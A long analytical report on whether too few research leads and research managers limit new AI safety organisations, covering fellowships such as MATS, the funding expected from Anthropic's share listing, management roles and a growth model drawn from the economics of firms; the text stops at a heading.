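# Does a shortage of experienced research managers limit new AI safety organisations?

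## The AI safety field, its training programmes and its new money

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a system's pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Technical researchers measure what AI models can do, test whether models deceive their users, try to work out what happens inside them, and develop ways of training and monitoring them so that people stay in control. Governance researchers study the laws, standards and agreements that would make companies and states take such precautions.

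### Who does the work

Much of the research comes from small independent organisations, most of them non-profits. Redwood Research works on ways to use AI models safely even when nobody can be sure of their intentions. METR measures how long a task a model can complete by itself, and Apollo Research tests whether models secretly scheme against their developers. The research institutes RAND and GovAI do much of the governance work. Some universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a few governments have their own institutes, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, also employ safety teams.

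Nobody keeps a register of people working on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. That is about a fifth of the workforce of Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees according to an Associated Press report carried by the Utah news site KSL in November 2026. McAleese's figure is only a rough guide. It is over a year old, it adds up estimates for individual organisations, and it depends heavily on whom one counts inside AI companies, where the same engineer may work on both safety and the product.

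### The usual route in

Most newcomers start with a reading group or an introductory course. Student societies run many of these, and so does BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches online. The next step is a fellowship, a paid programme of supervised research that often lasts about three months. Each fellow works on a project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually has a full-time job elsewhere and gives the fellow a few hours a week. Fellows who do well then apply for research jobs, sometimes with their mentor's employer.

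MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the fellowship that matters most here because much of the evidence about the field's shortages comes from its staff. MATS selects fellows, pays them, finds them mentors at the non-profits and the companies, and gives them office space and a research manager, who helps with planning and keeps the project moving. Some fellows stay on for an extension of several months. MATS staff therefore see many junior researchers and mentors, and they know which fellows get hired. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since a field short of trained people needs more training programmes.

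Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes careers that show how these steps connect. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard's student AI safety society, met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats, did MATS at Redwood, then took time off from university and has worked at Redwood since. Catherine Brewer went from Oxford's effective altruism group to two summer fellowships, the second at GovAI, and then became a grantmaker. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to do MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues. His case shows that someone can go from a fellowship to founding an organisation within months, though he had already completed most of a doctorate in machine learning.

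Bergal acknowledges that she chose these stories herself. She works on the team at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving that funds MATS, BlueDot Impact and many of the student groups. In a broader survey in 2023, her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or were likely to do so, to name the four strongest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. Only six people named MATS, but this is weak evidence about MATS today because the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when the programme had barely started, and because the team found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations it funded. The survey is better evidence that cheap early contact brings people into the field, though it does not show how many of them went on to run anything.

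Bergal also believes that many recent hires at places such as Apollo, Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found, or join early, organisations that train and recruit people for the field. If she is right, some of the missing leaders already work in AI safety but are not starting organisations. However, her claim is about training and recruitment, and choosing a research direction and judging the results take different skills.

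### One dominant funder

Until now, the independent part of the field has relied largely on money from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a way to give away their wealth. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from the couple's foundation through this grantmaker, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. KSL reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare. Bergal, whose team is one of three there that work on AI risk, puts her team's 2025 grants at over $150 million.

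A new organisation's prospects have therefore depended, to an uncomfortable degree, on whether a few people at Coefficient Giving had time to read its proposal and liked it.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its first public sale of shares on 18 November 2026. It sold the shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026) in the Fortune article *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two sessions later. Nearly all the promised money is in shares, so its value changes with the share price.

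Anthropic, its employees and its seven founders have together promised roughly 20% of the company, Reuters estimates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). The table values each part at the listing price of $83. For the employees' gifts and the company's match, it scales down TechCrunch estimates, reported by Canelakes, that assumed a price of about $95.

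| Source of the gifts | Value at $83 a share | How firm the commitment is | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but it also owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Employees' own gifts | About $20 billion | Depends on employees carrying out their pledges | A little now, most from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those gifts | About $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved shares for earlier pledges | As employees give |
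| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | About $112 billion | Not legally binding | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The total comes to almost $250 billion, but AI safety organisations should not plan on anything like that.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the next addition would need a share price of about $124.50. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is itself a company, and has yet to explain who will decide on its grants. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a listing, states that a trust can elect a majority of the board and that its trustees are meant to have no financial stake.

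Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announces the fund, lists safety research among the activities that Anthropic keeps inside the company because they also have commercial value. Its example of the fund's purpose is helping workers displaced by AI, and it mentions direct payments to particular groups of people. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The announcement leaves room for grants to AI safety non-profits but does not suggest that they will be a priority.

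The founders' pledge is larger but less binding. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists the seven founders' holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Four fifths of that is worth $113 billion at $83 a share, close to the $112 billion reported in Pollard's Associated Press article, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But Canelakes found that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing document. The founders have not settled on recipients, amounts or dates. They also face the longest lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell their shares. It lasts up to 365 days from 18 November, with some of their shares eligible for release after about 180 days.

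Gifts from Anthropic's employees are the most likely to reach AI safety organisations soon. About half of the company's staff take part in its donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. It has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The full match will leave the company only if employees follow through on their pledges.

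Timing is the other difficulty. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* (2026). After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* (2026) gives a more gradual timetable, based on the prospectus before the final pricing, with up to 316 million shares free to trade on the first day and up to 1.6 billion within 76 days. Those maximums also include shares held by officers, former staff and some other shareholders. Both timetables leave room for some giving this winter, though Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring.

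Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account that receives the gift at once and pays it out to charities later, on the donor's advice. The law sets no annual minimum for these payouts, so money that an employee has irrevocably given away can sit in the account for years before a charity uses it to hire anyone.

Anthropic has already committed far less in cash, and most of that goes to causes other than AI safety. Canelakes lists $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The item closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending and funds no research.

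Some employees had cash before the listing because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet on AI.) The $6 billion figure doesn't measure how much went to charity.

### How much could reach AI safety

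According to UA.News's summary of TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions, effective altruist groups and AI safety research are likely recipients. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and its followers also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Within AI safety, donors may well favour some kinds of group over others. Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, saying that employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might review AI companies' safety claims. According to the same article, much of the money is unlikely to go to groups such as PauseAI, which want AI development to stop.

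Even a small share of the employees' gifts and the match would be a lot of money for a field the size of AI safety. Together they come to about $66 billion at the listing price. If 2% of that reached AI safety over several years, the field would receive $1.3 billion, nearly nine times what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. The 2% is only an illustration, and the sum would shrink in proportion if the share price fell.

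The field has relied on a rich donor before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, non-profits that depended on grants from its charitable arm, the Future Fund, lost promised money, and some had to return what they had received. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares would not face similar demands for repayment, even if the company's value fell. That seems right, but it protects only gifts already made. A founder who hires a team in January because of a pledge for June still risks not receiving the money.

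"The challenge is that deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that matches donors with scientific projects, said in the Associated Press report that KSL carried. Many people in AI safety think the difficulty in their field is that new research organisations lack experienced people who can lead teams, supervise juniors and choose research directions, more than they lack money or junior researchers. This report tests that claim. The claim mattered less in practice while money was scarce, because a founder who found such a person still had to find the salary. Anthropic's donors can now pay many more salaries, so a shortage of people to fill senior posts would limit how much research the new money buys.

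## The different jobs called research management

In the summer of 2026, two AI safety non-profits each wanted to hire a research manager. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Manager* advertisement, for a post in San Francisco, offers $170,000 to $260,000 a year to a senior researcher with strong publications who would run a team's daily work and judge its quality. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Position* offers £44 an hour, with no guaranteed hours, to someone who would meet independent researchers about once a week and help them with plans, drafts and motivation. This manager would have no authority over the researchers and would not choose what they work on.

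Research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck", according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which reports a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. The article adds that an excellent research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. This description fits the post at CLR, but not the one at the Center for AI Safety, which gives most weight to research ability. The Center would rather train a great researcher to manage than hire an experienced manager with weaker research instincts.

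People debating the shortage conflate four jobs: the research lead, the mentor, the research manager and the senior operator. Someone who says the field lacks research managers could therefore mean any of them. Job titles don't reliably show which job a person does, so it is more useful to ask what decisions they make.

### Who decides what

A research lead sets a team's research direction and is responsible for the quality of its work, deciding which questions the team takes up, which experiments it abandons and whether a result is sound enough to publish. This takes research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and drop those that will not work. It also takes a lot of context, meaning working knowledge of the field's aims, arguments, organisations and people. *Research management*, an older 80,000 Hours profile, says that research managers sometimes help set an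 organisation's strategy, but usually only if they used to be researchers. A team that loses its lead can finish its current projects, but then nobody has the judgement to decide what should come next. The team may also keep publishing with nobody senior enough to spot a flawed experiment, a problem that is harder to notice from outside.

A mentor makes similar judgements about one fellow's project. ERA, a Cambridge fellowship for people starting research on existential risks, described the mentor's role in 2023 as helping to adjust the project's scope before the fellowship, discussing the subject with the fellow during it and commenting on the results. Mentors need to know their subject well, but they don't have to hire anyone or keep a team together for years. A fellow without a mentor can easily spend two months on an idea that an expert would have ruled out in the first week. Mentoring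 often takes time from people who lead research.

ERA's research managers selected the fellows, advised on their proposals, helped them find mentors, tracked their progress and stepped in when a fellow and mentor were not communicating well. They needed some understanding of the research, but most had little say over its direction. ERA originally called them "Cause Area Leads", a title that suggests a different job and, as ERA admits, may have attracted different applicants. Without a research manager, research continues more slowly, and someone more senior ends up chasing the deadlines. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* reports that experienced staff sometimes have to manage people when they would be more useful doing something else.

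A senior operator runs the parts of an organisation that are not research. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* described the two most common versions of the job. A chief operating officer helps make strategic decisions, then builds the hiring process, pay policy and management structure that carry them out. A chief of staff takes work off an executive, either by following most of the executive's meetings and decisions or by taking over one piece of work, such as a hiring round. Neither job requires designing experiments. If nobody fills these posts, the founder does the work, and the organisation can continue at its current size but will struggle to grow.

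It is less clear how much context a senior operator needs. In January, 80,000 Hours said that someone who had managed and grown a team of over 30 could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI. By July it was warning that even candidates with impressive careers would probably have to learn about AI safety before getting a job. The July advice deserves more weight because it rests on an in-depth investigation with expert interviews, while the January article mainly passes on one conversation. The reason given in July is also convincing. Senior operators sometimes stand in for the founder, and people who think humanity could go extinct within ten years will budget and take risks differently from the managers of an ordinary charity. 80,000 Hours expects well-defined jobs, such as building a personnel or IT system, to require less context.

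The July review also lists research managers alongside chief operating officers as people who can "scale" an organisation. Both help other people get more done, but a charity that needs someone to run its hiring and finances can't meet that need with a good research coach.

### A research manager's week

Three people who have worked as research managers at MATS published an account of the job when the programme was recruiting. Most of the work is conversation. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, went through a doctoral programme in AI at Berkeley and then decided against a research career. He talks with fellows and their mentors and helps them understand each other. He also helps the fellows stay productive and discusses what they will do after the programme. Jeffrey Heninger, who used to work on nuclear fusion, places the job somewhere between researcher and teacher. Some of his fellows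 want to go through the technical details with him, some need a schedule, and others mainly need someone to talk to about how hard the programme is. Avery Griffin, a former MATS fellow, says he has to find out in a 30-minute conversation how someone is doing, including what they are not telling him.

By ERA's figures, a manager spent between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week on each fellow. A weekly meeting took about an hour, and preparing for it took another half an hour. Reading drafts or checking code took up to half an hour a week, and discussing careers and ideas took up to an hour. Chance conversations in the office could add another hour, and messages half an hour. Before the programme, the manager also spent one to three hours in meetings and an hour or two reading, to work out how each fellow's project was supposed to do good. Afterwards, the manager spent an hour or two commenting on the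 finished work.

An agenda that ERA's managers adapted for the second week's meeting begins with any pressing worries, then turns to the fellow's midpoint presentation, where the manager is to stress that content matters more than polished slides. The manager then asks how the fellow's goals have changed, leaves time for whatever the fellow wants to discuss, and agrees on specific work for the following week. ERA found that weekly goals helped some fellows who kept underestimating how long tasks would take. One had planned to use software that turned out not to exist.

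Filan roughly estimates that a research manager with about six fellows adds 1.1 fellows' worth of work (6 × 0.18), since MATS fellows say that they get 18% more done, on average, because of their manager. He calls it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value. They depend on fellows guessing how productive they would have been without help, and these guesses vary a lot. One former fellow said that having Heninger as a manager had more than doubled their productivity. Comparing managers with average fellows also slightly overstates the benefit of managing, because many of MATS's managers have advanced technical degrees and some would probably have done more than an average fellow if they had stayed in research. Someone like Filan, who likes being around research but didn't want to do it for a living, gives up less by managing.

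Both programmes found that research managers need more than friendliness. MATS wants managers with enough technical knowledge and research experience to give useful feedback. At ERA, most fellows found technical discussions with their mentor considerably more valuable than those with their research manager, although a few said that their manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped the project. Some complained that the managers were too junior. ERA's findings come from an anonymous survey that a majority of fellows answered, but ERA suspects that unhappier fellows were less likely to reply.

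### Workload and pay

CLR estimates that each researcher takes two to three hours a week, including preparation and written comments, which is close to ERA's estimate. At that rate, six fellows would take 12 to 18 hours a week, leaving a full-time manager at MATS plenty of time for other work. Filan, for instance, has helped run mentor selection. MATS's senior research managers each lead three or four research managers and also support some fellows and mentors themselves. At six fellows per manager, each senior manager is indirectly responsible for 18 to 24 fellows.

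Other employers combine the work differently. GovAI's *Research Manager* advertisement, from 2025, describes one person serving about 15 researchers, a staff that GovAI expected to grow to more than 25 within a year or two. One person can do this because only the Research Scholars, who join for a year, have regular one-to-one meetings with the manager. The rest of the job is building systems for all staff, such as introductions for new staff, allocation of mentors, goal-setting and seminars on unfinished work. Knowledge of AI governance is a strong plus but not required. In Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, managing research takes up 70% of the post and running the fellowship programme takes up the rest. Pivotal Research in London sought managers for a two-month fellowship in which subject experts would guide the research, much as at ERA.

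| Employer | Whom the manager supports | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2026 | An in-house research team, including its performance | $170,000–260,000 a year |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, 2026 | Research fellows, for 70% of a full-time post | $100,000–145,000 a year |
| GovAI, 2025 | About 15 researchers, rising to more than 25 | £71,000–93,000 a year |
| Pivotal Research, 2024 | Fellows on a two-month programme | £42,000 a year, if full-time |
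| CLR, 2026 | About four independent researchers, for 11–17 hours a week including events | £44 an hour |

The Center for AI Safety's minimum salary is well above the most GovAI expected to pay, which GovAI converts to about $125,000. San Francisco salaries explain part of the gap, but the Center for AI Safety also asks for much more. Its manager turns the research director's vision into priorities, proposes new experiments, finds flaws in junior researchers' work and contributes to papers. This is largely a research lead's job with a research manager's added, although the director still controls the overall direction.

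### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorts people in technical AI safety into three types, which many people use when they discuss talent shortages. The types come from yams, Jones and colleagues, who proposed them after 31 anonymous interviews in 2024 with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others.

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and originate research agendas. They can usually run experiments too, but they choose between them based on their own theories about the problem. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is one example. Iterators are strong experimenters who learn fast from one result and go straight on to the next test. The main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators and as managers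 of people and projects. An Amplifier doesn't often come up with research ideas, and may be the "lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste".

"Amplifier" means roughly the same as "research manager". A research lead is usually either a Connector, if the team exists to pursue the lead's own idea, or an Iterator who has developed good taste by running many experiments. Mentors can also be either.

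These types describe what people are good at, which doesn't always match what their jobs make them responsible for. A Connector who works alone has an agenda but leads nobody. A mentor may be excellent on technical questions but have none of an Amplifier's skill with people. Senior operators fit the types least well. Yams and colleagues define an Amplifier as someone with some technical ability, but a chief operating officer who came from consulting may have none. A chief operating officer also has much more say over strategy than a lieutenant does.

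A bigger problem with using these types to judge what new organisations need is that the employers interviewed were existing organisations. Few of them wanted more Connectors, since most small organisations already had one, the founder. A commenter on the post objected that this was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Yams replied that the team had deliberately said little about what it takes to found new organisations. The low demand for Connectors is therefore weak evidence that the field has enough people who could start new organisations.

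### Three difficult cases

Several interviewees at growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with research vision and taste seemed less willing to compromise. This was only the impression of people who were trying to hire at the time, but they acted on it by looking for people with good interpersonal skills and some knowledge of AI safety, and leaving the vision to their existing leaders. Google DeepMind has gone further, according to yams, and has People Managers as well as Research Leads. A researcher with excellent judgement but poor management skills can then keep choosing the experiments while someone else deals with workloads, conflicts and careers.

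But research leads can't hand every management problem to someone else. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* (2026), signed "Austin", describes a technical manager whose staff must write down each morning what they will achieve that day, write again in the evening and prepare slides for their weekly meeting. Another researcher told Austin that the team is unhappy about this. A separate people manager could abolish the daily reports. But Austin's more basic complaint is about managers who specify every task without explaining why, and only the person who chose the direction can explain the reasons for it. Research leads therefore need at least enough skill with people to explain their choices, however much support they have.

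An able manager from industry who knows nothing about AI safety can't be a research lead or a mentor. They could perhaps do GovAI's job, though GovAI would prefer someone who knew the field. They would probably struggle at MATS unless they also had a technical background. As a senior operator, they might build a good payroll system straight away, but they would struggle to decide which groups to work with, or how much bad publicity to risk for a project, until they learned what the organisation is trying to prevent. How long that takes matters a great deal. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that Amplifiers were in good supply outside the field, and that organisations often successfully hired people with little AI safety experience for this role. Even so, too few were arriving to meet demand.

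The third case, a founder who has four researchers and does all four jobs, is the most relevant to new organisations. At CLR's two to three hours per person, coaching alone would take the founder 8 to 12 hours a week, before any fundraising, hiring or research. Yet the founder may never advertise for a manager. Yams and colleagues found that organisations with fewer than ten staff often have little need for Amplifiers, because they are usually short of money and their founders already have the necessary skills. A strong need appeared only at around 20 staff. The shortage of money may ease as Anthropic's donors start to give, and more small organisations might then hire help earlier. At present, counting vacancies would show no shortage of research managers at this organisation, even though its founder loses a day or more of research every week.

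The founder can fairly easily delegate much of the work besides research. Outside accountants can handle payroll and tax, and 8 to 12 hours of coaching a week would cost about £350 to £530 at CLR's rate. Choosing the research is harder to delegate. The founder can get advice from senior people, as many small organisations do, but someone on the team still has to decide what it works on and notice when the results are wrong. Five people can start a research organisation without a research manager or a chief operating officer, but they need a research lead.

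This is why it matters which shortage people mean. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers who could mentor and supervise junior ones. A few weeks later, its co-director told 80,000 Hours that the field needed research managers, who often don't need to be great researchers. Both shortages can exist, but they may differ in size and they need different remedies. Teachers, coaches and project managers with some technical knowledge could fill many of the research manager posts, whereas a senior researcher's judgement comes from years of doing research. Hiring more managers would still help with the lack of senior researchers if it freed up the senior researchers' time. How much it helps depends on what they now spend that time on, because a research manager can take over planning and chasing deadlines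 but usually can't tell a fellow whether an experiment was worth running.

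## How a shortage of supervisors would cap growth

Suppose a new organisation has one research lead, enough money for ten researchers and fifty good applicants. If the lead can properly supervise only five people, the organisation should hire five. A larger grant would go unspent, and more applicants would only let the lead be choosier. Supervision is then the limiting input, meaning that more of it would raise output more than extra money or applicants would.

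Applying the same argument to a whole field requires four premises. "Supervisor" here means a research lead or mentor, someone who can judge whether an experiment was worth running.

| Premise | Later evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Junior researchers need supervision to be productive | What employers say and whom they reject; attempts to do research with less supervision |
| One supervisor can handle only a few juniors | Records of organisations that grew quickly |
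| New supervisors emerge slowly, mostly by working under existing ones | Careers of current leads; results of management training |
| Outsiders and money cannot quickly replace them | Attempts to recruit leaders from elsewhere; comparisons with shortages of money, juniors, grantmakers and ideas |

The argument that a shortage of supervisors caps growth rests on four assumptions, and it fails if any of them is false. If junior researchers could work alone, they would not need a research lead. If a lead could supervise thirty people, organisations would rarely have to turn juniors away for lack of supervision. If six months of training produced a good lead, the shortage would not last long. And if a high salary could attract a lead from a university or an AI company, the underlying shortage would be of money.

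### Learning research by apprenticeship

In December 2020, Adam Gleave estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year and still mentor their staff adequately. He gave this estimate in a public question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker he helped to manage. In his view, more applicants would let organisations choose better people but not necessarily hire more of them. He had seen research taught successfully only through forms of apprenticeship, such as doctorates, residencies and work in a team of more experienced researchers. Technology start-ups grow much faster, but he pointed out that they don't teach each new hire to program from scratch.

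Apprenticeship matters because much of the skill is research taste. Published papers usually leave out the experiments a team abandoned and the reasons why. Someone who works beside the lead hears those reasons and learns early what is wrong with their own plans.

The employers that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 partly agree. Some fellows do good work only under close supervision, and a three-month project is often too short to tell them apart from people who can work independently. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls, though MATS Research doesn't give a number. It describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study.

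However, the teachers don't all have to come from AI safety. Gleave thought most of the extra juniors would do best to take a doctorate on any AI topic with good supervision, then move into safety work. He expected this to take three to five years, so people who took his advice at the time should have finished by now. Hobbhahn took a similar route before founding Apollo. Juniors can also learn some of what they need from books. *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists senior researchers' mentoring time as a bottleneck, then lists exercises, a textbook and seminars that would use less of it. These would work better for teaching methods than research taste.

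Willing mentors may not be scarce either. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that applications to mentor there were growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for applications to become a fellow. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. A programme short of mentors would be unlikely to reject most applicants unless they were not good enough. But mentoring is a much smaller commitment than leading a team, so these figures are weak evidence about the supply of research leads.

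### Penrose on the growth of firms

Edith Penrose described a similar limit in ordinary companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She argued that the capacity of a firm's existing managers limits how fast it can grow, even when it has plenty of opportunities. A firm can hire able people from outside, but they become fully useful as managers only after working with their new colleagues. The existing managers have to train them, which takes time away from running the firm, so its current work suffers if it hires too many at once. Once the newcomers have settled in, they can help train the next group, so the limit applies to the firm's rate of growth and not to its eventual size.

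AI safety organisations seem especially likely to hit this limit, since they want senior staff with a lot of context, much of which comes from working with people who already have it. But Penrose was writing about a single firm. A field can grow faster than any of its organisations by adding new ones, because ten new organisations can all absorb people at the same time. They still need ten people who can lead them, and Penrose's theory doesn't explain where a field finds those people.

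Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, tested Penrose's claim on about 145,000 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019, repeating an earlier study of Swedish firms. They compared each firm's growth in employees with its growth the year before, excluding staff gained by buying other companies. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in one year went with about 4.4 points less in the next, compared with about 1 point less in the Swedish study. The slowdown was larger among small Dutch firms (5.0 points) and young ones (5.4 points), which are the most similar to a new AI safety non-profit.

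These results fit Penrose's theory, but they don't show that overstretched managers caused the slowdown. A firm that has just grown may have used up its easiest opportunities, an explanation the study includes. The statistical method could also create an apparent slowdown. It compares each firm with its own average over a few years, so a year of unusually high growth raises that average and pushes the firm's other years below it. By a rough calculation, this alone could produce about 2 of the 4.4 points in the Netherlands and the whole 1 point in Sweden, even if growth were random from year to year.

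*The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) comes closer to testing the role of managers. Japanese firms that sent more expatriates to their American operations were better able to keep growing in consecutive periods. Penrose would predict this if the expatriates brought experience of the firm with them, but a firm that expects to grow also has more reason to send people.

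In the Dutch data, firms that bought another company grew slightly more slowly the next year, then slightly faster two to four years after the purchase. Even a whole team that arrives with its own managers seems to take time to absorb. An AI safety organisation that took over an existing research group might see the same delay, although most of the Dutch firms were in quite different businesses.

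### How many people one lead can supervise

*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) assumes that people differ in managerial talent and works out who becomes a manager and who an employee. In this model, each firm has one manager, and more talented managers run larger firms. If research leads differ in the same way, a field can't solve a shortage just by promoting more people. Organisations tend to promote their most promising researchers first, so each further promotion is likely to produce a lead who can supervise fewer people. Each promotion also takes a productive researcher away from full-time research.

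In Lucas's model, pay adjusts until the number of people who want to manage matches the number of firms. A shortage of managers in AI safety can therefore last only if something prevents this adjustment. The obstacle could be the years that a lead needs to learn the job, or it could be that non-profits don't offer enough to attract people who could already do it.

The number of juniors a lead can supervise also depends on what they can do without help. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes organisations in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass harder ones to specialists. A lead with 20 hours a week for supervision can support five juniors who each need four hours. If better training lets the juniors settle half of their questions themselves, the same lead can support ten.

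This helps explain why employers who are short of supervisors become selective. MATS Research found that they look for people who need very little supervision, often experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. These recruits cost more in salary but take up less of the lead's time. Hiring a research manager can also free some of that time.

Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that passing problems upwards raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that the first empirical studies had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. But a research lead can probably supervise fewer people than a law partner can. A junior lawyer can often tell that a question is too hard and ask a partner, whereas a junior researcher may run a flawed experiment for weeks without noticing,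 so the lead has to check the work even when nobody has asked for help.

### An illustrative growth model

A simple model shows how these limits combine. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real organisation.

Let M be the number of leads, N the number of staff they supervise, and s the span of supervision. N cannot exceed s × M. If money and applicants are plentiful, organisations fill every place, so N = sM. Each year a share p of the staff become leads and a share q of the leads depart. Next year's number of leads is therefore:

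M + pN − qM = M × (1 + ps − q)

If each lead supervises s staff, a share p of staff become leads each year and a share q of leads leave, the number of leads grows at a yearly rate of ps − q. Suppose each lead supervises five people, 10% of staff become leads each year and 15% of leads leave. A field with 100 leads and 500 staff would gain 50 leads and lose 15 in a year, a growth rate of 35%, and the resulting 135 leads could supervise 675 people. If only 3% of staff became leads each year, promotions would just replace departures and the field would stop growing, even with unlimited money for junior salaries.

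Now suppose that promotion takes two further years. This year's new leads then come from the staff of an earlier and smaller field. If the number of leads multiplies by g each year, staff numbers two years ago were 1/g² of today's. The growth factor has to satisfy:

g = 0.85 + 0.5/g²

In this model, 85% of leads stay each year and new leads join them. If staff take two years longer to become leads, growth falls from 35% to about 20% a year, even though the same share of staff eventually become leads.

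Outside hires can make up for most of this. If organisations recruit experienced people equal to 20% of their leads each year, the 0.85 becomes 1.05 and g rises to about 1.33. Over five years, the field would grow to about 2.5 times its size at 20% a year, and to more than four times at 33%. These hires have to come from outside AI safety, because a lead who moves between AI safety organisations doesn't change the total.

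The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the version with the two-year delay and no outside hires.

| Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Each lead supervises 3 people instead of 5 | 10% |
| Each lead supervises 8 people instead of 5 | 31% |
| 5% of staff become leads each year instead of 10% | 7% |
| 30% of leads depart each year instead of 15% | 11% |
| Outside hires equal 20% of leads and can lead at once | 33% |
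| Outside hires equal 20% of leads but need two years first | 28% |

The 28% is probably too high because it leaves out the time existing leads would spend teaching the newcomers, which is the constraint Penrose had in mind.

Larger teams help less than they seem to if juniors learn less in them. Moving from five juniors per lead to eight immediately gives the field 60% more juniors. But if the share who become leads falls from 10% to 6% because each junior gets less attention, growth after that is slightly slower than before. An organisation might still accept this, particularly if it thinks the next few years matter most.

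Most of the growth rates in the table fall within Gleave's range of 10–30%, and Kidd puts the growth in working researchers at 25% a year. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because slightly different assumptions would give almost any growth rate between zero and 35%.

The model also treats leads at old and new organisations alike, but founding an organisation takes time away from supervision. A lead who leaves a team of five and spends two days a week on fundraising and hiring may be able to supervise only three people at first. The field then has two fewer places for juniors until the founder gets help or the old team finds another lead. The new organisation may still be worth founding if it pursues a better research direction or can eventually grow in a way that the old one could not.

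### When money becomes the limit

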